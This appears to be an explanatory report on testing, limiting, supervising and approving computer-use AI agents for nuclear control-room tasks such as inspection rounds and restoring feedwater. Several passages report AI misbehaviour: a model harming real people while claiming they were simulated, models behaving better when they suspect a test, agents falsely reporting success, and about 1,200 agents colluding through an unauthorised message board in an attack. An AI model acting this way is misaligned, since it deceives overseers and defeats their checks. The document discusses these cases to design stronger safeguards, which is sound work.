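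Rare events need their own tests. If an event occurs in one run in 1,000, a random set of 2,995 runs contains it about three times on average, but has a 5% chance of not containing it, in which case an agent that always mishandles the event could pass. Plant staff could instead run 299 varied versions of each rare event they worry about, or 5,980 runs for 20 events. This wouldn't cover events that nobody thought of. For example, before 1979, few people would have written a scenario in which the pressuriser level rises while the reactor loses water.

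Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the scoring misses half of the agent's failures, 2,995 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates of 0.002 or higher. An automated judge would make this kind of error if it accepted the right value under the wrong tag.

The results apply only to the combination the plant tested, including the model version, its instructions, the screen layout and the program that controls the mouse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

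A plant could still catch obvious harm from an update within days by running the same scenarios before and after it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this method to count the tasks that an agent stopped or started solving reliably after a change. With cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude lost 20 more tasks than it gained. But if a plant found no harm in 100 scenarios, it still couldn't count 2,995 earlier runs as evidence for the new version.

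### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is in a simulator may behave differently from how it would in a plant. More simulator runs can't correct for this, because the same problem affects all of them.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, describes a security test in which a model, Claude Mythos 5, took harmful actions aimed at real people and wrongly stated that those people were simulated. A control-room agent could make the same mistake and treat a real alarm as part of an exercise.

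An agent can also look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better in simulated versions of the incident, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being evaluated. They left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of some results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

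They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. A plant should treat failures on its simulator the same way. Good behaviour by an agent that has recognised it is being tested should count for less, and the formulas above don't account for this.

Evaluators can make tests harder for an agent to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports test runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. For a plant, a full-scope training simulator already reproduces the control room's displays. An agent might still recognise a test by how often accidents happen, because real plants don't lose feedwater every half hour. Testers could place each fault in an otherwise uneventful 12-hour shift, but 2,995 such shifts would take about four years on one simulator.

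## Which limits on an agent make its errors less dangerous?

The most useful limits on an agent still work when nobody has noticed its error. The surest is to give the agent no access to the controls. If it must operate them, a protection system that it can't affect reduces the danger far more than having a person approve each action, because people miss many errors that look plausible.

### How reliable the agent has to be

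The reliability an agent needs depends on what its errors can affect. Suppose an agent adjusts a feedwater valve 1,000 times a year, and the acceptable rate of serious accidents from this work is one in 10,000 years. If every wrong adjustment caused an accident, the agent could make only one error in 10 million adjustments. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million error-free test runs. At half an hour each, these would take about 1,700 years on one simulator.

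Now put a protection system behind the agent that fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act:

accidents per year = adjustments per year × agent's error probability × protection system's failure probability

0.0001 = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001

The requirement now allows the agent one error in 10,000 adjustments. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 runs without an error, or six days on 100 simulators. These figures are assumptions, but they show how a previously untestable requirement becomes one a plant could test.

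As in the tank example, the multiplication is valid only if the agent and the protection system fail independently. If one in 100 of the agent's errors has a cause that also defeats the protection system, such as a shared level sensor stuck at a high reading, the protection system's failure probability after an agent error is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is 11 times higher than before. The table shows how quickly the safety margin shrinks.

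| Share of agent errors that also defeat the protection system | Years between accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 910 |
| 1 in 10 | 99 |

A better protection system would hardly help, because if one agent error in 100 shares a cause with a failure of that system, even a system that never failed for any other reason would allow an accident every 1,000 years. The plant has to remove the shared causes by using separate sensors and giving the agent an account that can't bypass the protection system or change its limits. The calculation also leaves out errors the protection system wasn't designed to catch, such as an adjustment that slowly wears out a pump.

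### What the agent may do

A plant can limit an agent in at least five ways. One is to let the agent only read or advise, so that it can't move equipment. The other limits apply to agents that act, and a plant can combine them.

| Limit | What the agent can do | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Open displays and record values | It reads the wrong tag, and the crew relies on the value |
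| Advising | Recommend an action that a person carries out | The operator follows bad advice |
| Fixed list | Take only the actions on the list | It takes a permitted action at the wrong time |
| Checks on value and plant state | Take actions that pass the checks | It enters a wrong value that is within range |
| Human approval | Take actions that a person has accepted | The person approves a wrong action |

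Even an agent that only reads data needs to use the mouse to open displays, so it could also click a control by mistake. The plant should therefore block control commands through the permissions of the agent's account, because the agent may not follow an instruction to leave the controls alone.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes GPT-4o as an adviser, guiding the start-up of a small-reactor testbed from idle to power generation. The model quoted readings accurately and asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous. This was one scenario, so it provides little evidence about rare errors.

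Software can instead check the operator. Park and colleagues describe an earlier system that compares an operator's intended action with the procedure and intervenes if the action looks wrong. This may be one of the safer uses for an agent, provided the agent only warns. A false warning wastes time, and a missed error leaves the crew no worse off than they would be without the agent, at least until they start relying on its warnings.

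A fixed list of permitted actions is hard to enforce on an agent that clicks, because a click at the same coordinates can open a harmless trend chart on one display and a valve on another. To enforce the list, the plant could build a display that contains only the permitted controls, or replace clicks with named commands.

### The procedure-graph prototype

The feedwater prototype that Park and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University uses named commands, and combines a fixed list with checks. It represents the procedure as a graph of 99 nodes joined by 85 links. The nodes stand for steps, conditions and pieces of equipment. The prototype works in a loop:

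1. It reads the simulator's state and finds the current step in the graph.
2. The language model chooses a permitted action, such as starting a pump or moving to the next step, and gives a reason.
3. The checking layer tests whether the action has the right form and an allowed value, and whether the simulator can carry it out in its current state.
4. The simulator carries out the action if the layer accepts it.
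5. The log records the action, the verdict and the simulator's state.

The log also keeps rejected attempts, so engineers could spot an agent that repeatedly tries something forbidden. Park and colleagues rely on the recorded actions and states rather than trusting the model's explanation of why it acted. This seems right, given how often agents wrongly report success.

The demonstration didn't measure performance, so it doesn't show how often the model would choose wrongly or how many realistic errors the layer would stop. The layer also doesn't yet fully check whether an action serves the purpose of the current step, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

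The layer could also block correct actions. In one of the demonstration's tests, it rejected the answer "FALSE" at step 2.3 because it found no matching link in the graph. If someone had left out a link by mistake, the layer would reject a correct answer in the same way. The graph has 99 nodes and 85 links, so it must have at least 14 unconnected pieces. There may be a good reason for this, but a plant would want to check whether any links are missing. The layer also rejected a reactor trip. Shutting down is often the safe choice when something is badly wrong, so the plant would have to decide whether an agent may request a trip at any step.

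Checks can also come after an action. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) present TaskVM, a system for ordinary applications in which the user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. A separate verifier then checks both against fresh screenshots. TaskVM met every condition on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent without this structure, and took about 2.2 times as long. The three-task difference could easily be due to chance. The agent and the verifier also ran on the same model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can still fail together.

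TaskVM labels actions as reversible, compensatable (the effect remains, but another action can offset it) or irreversible, which may be more useful to a plant. These labels would be a sensible basis for deciding which actions need approval, though an action's label can change with time. For example, closing a feedwater valve is reversible for a few minutes, but not after the steam generator has dried out.

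A plant would need to test any checks it chose with the exact model it planned to use, because the ten safeguards in NRT-Bench helped GPT-5.4 mini but not Claude Haiku 4.5.

### NuHF-Claw: limits that follow the operator's state

Xiao and colleagues designed NuHF-Claw to change what an agent may do according to the estimated risk of human error. One component maps the procedure onto the control-room screens. A simulated operator predicts how long the real operator will need, and a language model estimates the chance of a wrong decision using the NRC's IDHEAS method. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. The agent may help with minor navigation between screens when the risk is low, but when it is high the agent may only explain the risk and suggest actions, which a person must approve.

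The test used a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese reactor design. Graduate students worked through shutdown procedures for 20 to 40 minutes each. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. It reports on workload estimates, the mapping of procedures to screens, and how well predicted times matched real ones. It doesn't report how many errors people made with and without the gate, so we don't know whether the gate prevents any.

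The design also requests human approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator is least likely to check carefully. A plant might do better to postpone the agent's less urgent suggestions at such times.

The risk estimate can also be slow, taking up to 150 seconds, an eighth of the 20 minutes assumed earlier for restoring feedwater. It assumes a narrow spread of operators' response times, with the 95th-percentile operator taking only about 1.6 times as long as the median. Chang's review of simulator studies suggested twice the median for long tasks and up to six times for short ones, so the gate could underestimate the risk that an operator runs out of time.

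### Is a screen the right interface?

Agents often work better with commands than with a screen, if the plant can provide a good set of commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents and command-line agents on the same 440 desktop tasks, with the same starting states and checks. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. After the researchers added missing commands, the command-line figure rose to 69.3%. They used the tasks' own checks to guide the additions, which may have inflated the result, but missing commands clearly explained much of the original gap.

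Software can generate such commands automatically. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) describes ANIS, a system that tries out an application's functions and keeps those whose effects are still there after saving and reopening the file. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 68.5% of 368 tasks in at least one of three attempts using the developers' programming interface, 72.3% using the generated commands, and 74.5% when ten more commands were added that each covered a whole goal, such as laying out a map for printing. The study didn't compare these commands with clicking.

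Commands for reading back a result mattered more than the extra convenience. When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use them, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. They also found functions that let a program set a value but not read it directly. A plant interface with this flaw would repeat the problem at Three Mile Island, where a light showed the command sent to a valve and not the valve's position. Reading back isn't enough on its own, though. Of the 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file was wrong, 416 included an independent look at the result.

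For a plant, the main advantage of commands is that they make limits enforceable. A checking layer can accept or reject "set feedwater valve 2 to 60%" as written, but to check a click, something must first work out what is under the pointer.

Limiting an agent to the operator's screen may make its errors less dangerous. Yang and colleagues restrict TaskVM to visible information and ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, because hidden routes could give an agent powers that a human user lacks. In a control room, the operator's screen might require confirmation or block a command that would go through over a direct connection. These checks should be built into the control equipment so that they apply to every route. Working through the screen also makes the agent easier for operators to follow, because they know the displays.

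### Would a person catch the error?

Recent studies of people supervising agents are discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

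If operators caught 39% of an agent's errors, as these participants did, requiring their approval would extend the time between accidents in the first example from 10,000 years to about 16,500. The protection system extended it from 10 years to 10,000. Trained operators might do better than these participants, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners only 17%. But there were only seven advanced programmers, and they still missed more than two in five defects.

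After a visible failure, people also soon went back to checking less closely. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but the result matters because an agent in a plant might work correctly for months between errors.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking a computer-use agent. In one run, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and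 they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, which may have been too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. A new agent that does well in its first weeks could have the same effect on a crew.

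An agent's success rate may not indicate how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A plant would have to measure how much review its own agent needs before deciding how many people to assign.

#### Evidence from control rooms

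Research on older kinds of automation is more mixed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

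Few of those studies involved professionals doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020) therefore analysed an experiment with licensed nuclear crews on a full-scope simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and their handling of failures didn't get measurably worse.

The experiment doesn't show whether professionals notice when the aid itself is wrong, which is what matters for approving an agent's actions. Wickens and colleagues point out that the failure was in the plant, where a valve didn't close. The computerised procedure system that helped the crews never made a mistake. The experiment may also have had too few crews to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

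In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic with automation that missed six of 30 conflicts between aircraft. Students whose automation only highlighted possible conflicts dealt with the missed ones faster than students whose automation normally resolved conflicts for them. This supports limiting an agent to advice when people must be ready to take over. However, the participants were students, and automation that misses one conflict in five keeps people more alert than a good agent would.

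Other results favour more automation. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in simulated steam-generator control. High automation and a scheme called "consensual operation" gave the best combined results. An agent could therefore improve everyday operation and still leave the crew less able to handle its rare errors.

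*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when the automation ran individual components. The study could not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedure steps itself, the kind most like a computer-use agent.

#### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why human supervision might be weakest where a plant needs it most. Companies automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than the person can, the person can't check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check the details, the computer has to work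 by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when that is less efficient. An agent that sends five actions between screenshots would not meet this condition.

Asking people to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Careful checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

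In the longer term, operators lose skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but loses that ability without practice. Operators taking over from automation also lack up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. If an agent stopped halfway through restoring feedwater, the crew would not have that time.

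Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. The first generation of supervisors can draw on skills from years of manual work, but their successors won't have done that work. A plant's crews could therefore supervise an agent well at first, with the loss of skill only discovered a decade later, when the people who learned the job without the agent have retired.

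## What would approving an agent for one task involve?

To approve an agent for the inspection round, a plant would have to show that one fixed version can do the round at that plant, then let it work unseen and later under supervision. Plants already do most of this for people or equipment. Approving an agent to restore feedwater is much harder, because watching it on the live plant reveals very little about how it would handle a rare emergency. For either task, the plant must also decide what happens when the developer replaces the model, perhaps within months. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a procedure for approving a computer-use agent.

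### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

Approval for one task would naturally take the form of a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also requires a safety case, which UL describes as consisting of claims, arguments and evidence.

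For the inspection round, one claim might be that the agent records the 29 values accurately enough for the crew to rely on them. The evidence might be 1,000 simulated rounds without a serious error. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, for example because the simulator runs the plant's own display software and the rounds included the faults that occur there. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for putting evidence directly under a claim with no argument between them. The argument is needed here because the simulated rounds would prove little if the simulator's screens had no near-identical tags.

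A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the case if justified. For example, the scoring might compare only numbers, in which case it would pass an agent that read tag A instead of tag B. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing these doubts. A plant could keep a list of them, with the evidence that would settle each one. This would make it harder to produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a case that rubber-stamps a decision.

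A well-written safety case can still describe an unsafe agent. UL 4600 assessments mainly check whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. UL states that the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so the plant or its regulator has to choose both.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best-known method for assuring the safety of machine learning. Developers use AMLAS to build safety evidence while they are making a component. It has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a system that brakes when it detects pedestrians. AMLAS suits a team that controls its own training data, but a plant that buys access to a general-purpose model couldn't supply much of the evidence.

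The same gap appears in the UK's approach to computer-based systems in nuclear plants, which requires evidence of excellent development and a separate, independent assessment. A report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation finds that AI causes problems for both, because good practice for developing AI is unsettled and independent assessors can often do little more than test the finished model from outside. For a general-purpose agent, most of the safety argument would therefore have to rest on limits outside the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "inability arguments", which hold that a system can't cause the harm in question. A plant could make a strong argument of this kind for the inspection round if the agent's account can't send commands.

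### What recent papers propose

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power grids, robots and vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. In all four fields, the most credible systems had restricted autonomy. In grid research, for example, language models interpret requests and conventional software does the calculations. A plant would first need to know the limits beyond which an agent's results no longer hold, but researchers had not systematically worked these out in any of the four fields.

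For reactors, *GURU* (2026) describes a design in which a learned model proposes and ranks actions but has no safety authority. A validated physics model makes the decision, and conventional protection takes over if an action would break a hard limit.

Other papers propose a sequence of stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes from offline tests and simulators to shadow operation, then limited use, and finally full use once engineers have tested monitoring and a way to return to the old system. *CAGE-1* (2026), written for businesses, defines five levels, from a sandbox to an agent that runs whole approved workflows, and advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve information or need approval for each action. Both sequences are sensible but include few numerical criteria that a plant could use to decide when to move to the next stage.

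Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), also written for ONR, is more cautious about timing. It places control-room AI in its last phase, three to ten years away, and Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first phase. The risk ratings depend partly on whether anyone would notice a failure. A reading from the wrong tag can look plausible, so Adelard's scheme would rate the round as medium risk if mistakes could have even a minor effect on safety. Even though the round is read-only, it would be rated low risk only if mistakes could have no effect on safety.

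### The inspection round, step by step

The table shows where each step comes from. "Inference" means the step follows from the evidence on agents and operators, but no source appears to have proposed it for a control-room agent.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Scope and operating conditions | Existing practice for operators and vehicles, published proposal for agents |
| Hazard analysis | Existing practice for equipment |
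| Reliability target | Existing practice for equipment, but the figure used here is an inference |
| Simulator examination | Existing practice for operators, with misleading displays added by inference |
| Comparison with licensed crews | Inference, though a US bill has a similar test for trucks |
| Shadow operation | Published proposal |
| Supervised use | Existing practice for trainees, published proposal for AI |
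| Change control | Existing practice for plant equipment, but which change voids an agent's approval is an inference |
| Stop tests | Published proposal |
| Review and withdrawal | Existing practice for operators, but the triggers used here are an inference |

**Scope.** The plant first writes down exactly what it is approving. For the round, this could be one agent version reading 29 named values once a day through a read-only account while the plant runs steadily. If an alarm flood starts or a display looks unfamiliar, the agent stops and a person finishes the round. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends replacing a single "autonomy level" with separate statements of who sets the goal, who turns it into actions, which limits are outside the model, and who is responsible for surprises.

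**Hazards.** Engineers then list what could go wrong and how they would detect it. The agent could read the wrong tag, confuse units, copy yesterday's value, or record a reading it never took. Saving the screenshot behind each value would let someone check for all of these errors later. The safety case also has to cover the risk that operators may become less aware of the plant when they stop doing the round.

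**Target.** The target should mainly limit how often the agent misses an abnormal value. A reasonable upper limit is 0.003, THERP's probability that an operator reads the wrong one of several similar displays. If the round turns up ten abnormal values a year, an agent at that limit would miss one about every 33 years. The plant also needs a limit on false reports, which waste the crew's time. For weld inspection, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports an industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, shown with 95% confidence. That standard is far less strict, which shows that a target depends on the task and the other safeguards around it.

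**Simulator examination.** Each test round could include one abnormal value among 28 normal ones. About 1,000 independent rounds without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the target. At half an hour each, these rounds would take three weeks on one simulator. Some should include a frozen value, a bad-quality flag, or a false message that tag C is out of service and tag A should be used instead. The examiners should write the scenarios themselves, keep them from the developer, and fail any agent that tries to operate a control.

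*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* introduces sensor disagreement and other injected faults only after supervised trials. That order is meant for physical systems such as laboratory robots, where causing a fault can damage something. A plant with a full-scope simulator can inject faults safely, so it has no reason to wait. Waiting is also risky, because a real sensor could fail on the agent's first day.

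**Comparison with crews.** Giving licensed operators the same rounds would show whether the target is realistic. A US bill on autonomous trucks would similarly require manufacturers to show that a truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Twenty operators doing five rounds each would take 2,900 readings. At an error rate of 0.003, they would make about nine mistakes, enough to place their true rate roughly between 0.0014 and 0.006. Few control-room tasks give operators so many chances to make a mistake in so little time. But matching the operators' error rate wouldn't be enough if the agent's mistakes were worse, or if the copies at every plant made the same mistake.

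**Shadow operation.** The agent now reads the live displays from its own workstation while an operator does the official round, and nobody uses the agent's record. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, calls this the most important discipline in a 90-day plan for introducing an agent. It can reveal missing data, false escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. (The guide also puts safety control on its list of uses to avoid.)

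Shadow operation suits the inspection round unusually well because the agent does the whole job, and the only difference is that nobody uses its record. Ninety daily rounds would give 2,610 readings, enough to find ordinary problems. Only two or three of those readings would be abnormal, so the rounds can't replace the simulator. Operators shouldn't see the agent's readings before taking their own. When the two disagree, a third person should check the screenshots, since the operator may be wrong.

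If the plant's data archive already stores all 29 values, the agent is easy to check, but ordinary software could probably do the round without an agent.

**Supervised use.** At first an operator would re-read all 29 values before anyone relied on the record. ONR suggests applying strict controls while an AI system's reliability is uncertain and relaxing them where experience shows they are unnecessary. In one of ONR's two trial cases, an AI system sorts weld radiographs. A qualified person reviews every film with a serious defect but only some of the films the system cleared.

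The equivalent here would be for an operator to re-read every abnormal value and three others chosen at random, without first seeing what the agent wrote. If the agent misread the same tag every day, this check would catch it within 30 days about 96% of the time. It would catch a single isolated misreading only about 10% of the time, so the earlier stages have to show that isolated misreadings are rare.

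### What changes for restoring feedwater

The scope can't exclude abnormal conditions, because the task begins with one. Instead, the plant has to define a safe stopping point for every step. The hazard analysis also has to cover delays, since a correct action can be dangerous if it comes too late, and the reliability target has to include timing.

The simulator examination becomes the main evidence, and the simulated plant keeps running while the agent thinks. The agent can still be compared with crews, but the comparison is weaker because crews remember the scenarios.

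Shadow operation is largely unable to test how the agent handles a loss of feedwater. A plant might run for years without one, so 90 days would probably produce no relevant events. Even if one occurred, the recording would properly test only the agent's first decision. If the agent proposes starting pump B but the crew opens a valve instead, the agent then responds to a plant that the crew has changed, and nobody learns what its own choice would have led to. Engineers could load the plant's state from just before the disagreement into a simulator and let the agent continue from there, but that would be another simulator test.

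Supervision also protects much less during a loss of feedwater than it does for the round. According to Adelard's research for ONR, supervision works only if the person can recognise the need to step in and still reach a safe state in time. An operator who carefully checks every proposal would gain little over doing the procedure without the agent.

A plant could more plausibly approve an agent to advise the crew, or to make small adjustments within a range that engineers have shown to be harmless. A design like the one in *GURU* might eventually justify a larger role, because a validated model would check each action. But that would require evidence that the model is accurate during an accident, when conditions are furthest from normal. Adelard's scheme gives its highest risk rating to failures that are hard to detect and significantly affect safety, and Adelard accepts that AI may not be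 feasible for some safety-critical work.

### When the model or its supplier changes

An agent's developer can change its behavior overnight without changing its name. The approval therefore has to specify the exact combination of model and software that the plant tested, including the account's permissions and the screen resolution.

In their 2024 paper, quoted by MeriTalk, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow, methodical way of making changes. The software around the agent changes too. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats maintenance as a separate stage in which models, interfaces and tools drift after release.

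ONR advises that not every change requires complete revalidation, and that companies should assess each change's impact to decide how much to repeat. This works well for a display, where engineers can see what changed, but badly for the model itself. Adelard's research for ONR explains that altering a model to correct one error can affect its behaviour on every input, and that developers can't predict these effects except in the simplest models. The following rules are inferred from those two points.

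| Change | Consequence for the approval |
|---|---|
| New model, or more training of the old one | It ends, and the new version starts again from the simulator examination |
| New instructions or mouse-control program | The plant suspends it until the agent passes the examination again |
| New layout or tag names on one display | The plant suspends it for that display and repeats the relevant tests |
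| Security update to the workstation | The plant repeats a fixed set of test rounds before the agent resumes |
| Another task or plant | It doesn't apply, and the plant needs a new safety case |

The last row follows UK advice. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends assuming that existing training data is no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation.

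These rules would leave the plant using old models. Three weeks of simulator tests, 90 days of shadow operation and perhaps three months of close supervision add up to almost seven months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had released a successor, Opus 5, by July, so a plant that always switched to the newest model might never finish approving one.

The plant therefore needs the approved version to stay available for years. If it runs the model on site, it can keep a copy and check that the file hasn't changed. If a remote supplier runs the model, the plant has to trust the supplier's word that nothing has changed, because the supplier could change how it runs the model and keep the same version name. Daily tests on a fixed set of screens might reveal a large change but not a subtle one. Keeping an old version also carries risk, since attackers may learn its weaknesses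 and the supplier may stop fixing them.

ONR advises companies to settle these matters, including secure and traceable updates, early in their dealings with suppliers. It warns that suppliers may cite intellectual property when a plant asks for evidence. Adelard lists the difference between local and remote hosting as a question that still needs research. If the agent loses its connection during the inspection round, a person can do the round instead, provided someone still knows how. Losing the connection while restoring feedwater would be a hazard that the safety case has to address.

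### Showing that the agent stops

When a supervisor tells a human operator to stop, everyone can see whether they do. An agent may have several actions waiting, and the program running it could carry them out after the model has replied that it will stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should have no access to systems until they pass a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop is no longer doing anything and can no longer reach those systems.

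In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a practical test for telecoms networks. An authorised employee asks the agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including some queued for later, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that the queued changes never ran, the agent's credentials no longer work, any tasks it delegated have ended, and the logs recorded it all.

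Both pieces are commentary and report no drill results, but the test is easy to run and would transfer well to a plant. For the inspection round, the crew could press a stop switch after the agent has requested five display changes and completed two. The control system's own log should then show no further input from the agent. The switch should cut off the agent's mouse and keyboard directly, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

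Stopping an agent that controls feedwater doesn't stop the plant, and a valve that has begun to open may keep moving. The drill would therefore have to interrupt the agent at every step of the procedure and check whether a crew could safely take over from there.

A plant with several agents should test them together. Homeland Security Newswire describes OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Testing each agent alone couldn't have revealed this coordination. The research agents had reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a plant.

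### Incidents, re-examination and withdrawal

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a link between a safety case and data from actual operation. For the round, the plant could count misreadings found in the daily sample, unnecessary calls for help and attempts to open displays outside the scope.

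The plant can use these counts to set a withdrawal rule in advance. Re-reading three random values a day gives 1,095 checks a year. An agent that misreads 0.3% of values would make about three errors in that sample and would have about a 2% chance of making eight or more, so eight errors would be good grounds for withdrawing approval. The plant should suspend approval immediately after some events, such as a failed stop test, a recorded reading with no screenshot behind it, or an unannounced change of model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent.

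Plants already report serious events to regulators, but a misread pressure that a colleague corrected would rarely qualify. For agents, the reporting threshold should be much lower, and reports should quickly reach every plant using the same version, because another copy may make the same mistake on a similar screen. This would also avoid repeating the failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse.

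The agent should be retested every year, even though a fixed model doesn't forget its training, because the plant ages, displays change, and the crew's habits change as they come to trust the agent. The test should include the crew and use new scenarios, some of them from incidents elsewhere. Operators should also keep doing some rounds themselves, or the plant won't be able to withdraw the agent when necessary.

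### Who examines, and who is liable

No existing body has all the necessary skills. The NRC's examiners know how to judge an operator on a simulator, but not how a model might recognise that it is being tested. Organisations that evaluate AI, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, know how to mislead an agent but not what a wrong feedwater setting does. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a pass. The obvious answer is a joint team in which licensing examiners choose the critical actions, AI evaluators design the misleading screens, and neither group is paid according to the result.

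ONR's project suggests that such cooperation is feasible. It brought together ten partners, including nuclear companies, other regulators, the testing company TÜV SÜD and the University of York, and finished in seven months. The project found no fundamental reason why its two trial uses couldn't fit existing UK regulation. But both uses relied on narrow, fixed image-recognition models, which ONR considers easier to validate than generative AI. ONR's report also isn't a formal regulatory position.

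The examiners would also lack agreed criteria. Regulators and companies in the Nuclear Energy Agency's plant-monitoring exercise recommended that working groups develop good practice in several areas, including standards for verifying and validating AI, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself isn't enough where safety is at stake, so an examiner shouldn't give much weight to an agent's explanation of its reasoning, however convincing.

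The rules on liability are clearer than those on examination. In the UK, the company that holds the nuclear site licence can pass some tasks to suppliers, but the nuclear regulator, ONR, states that the company remains legally accountable. Nuclear liability laws in many countries make the company that runs a plant responsible for damage from an accident, whoever made the mistake. The company could try to recover money from the agent's developer under their contract, but the developer would have a strong defence if it had ruled out safety-critical use.

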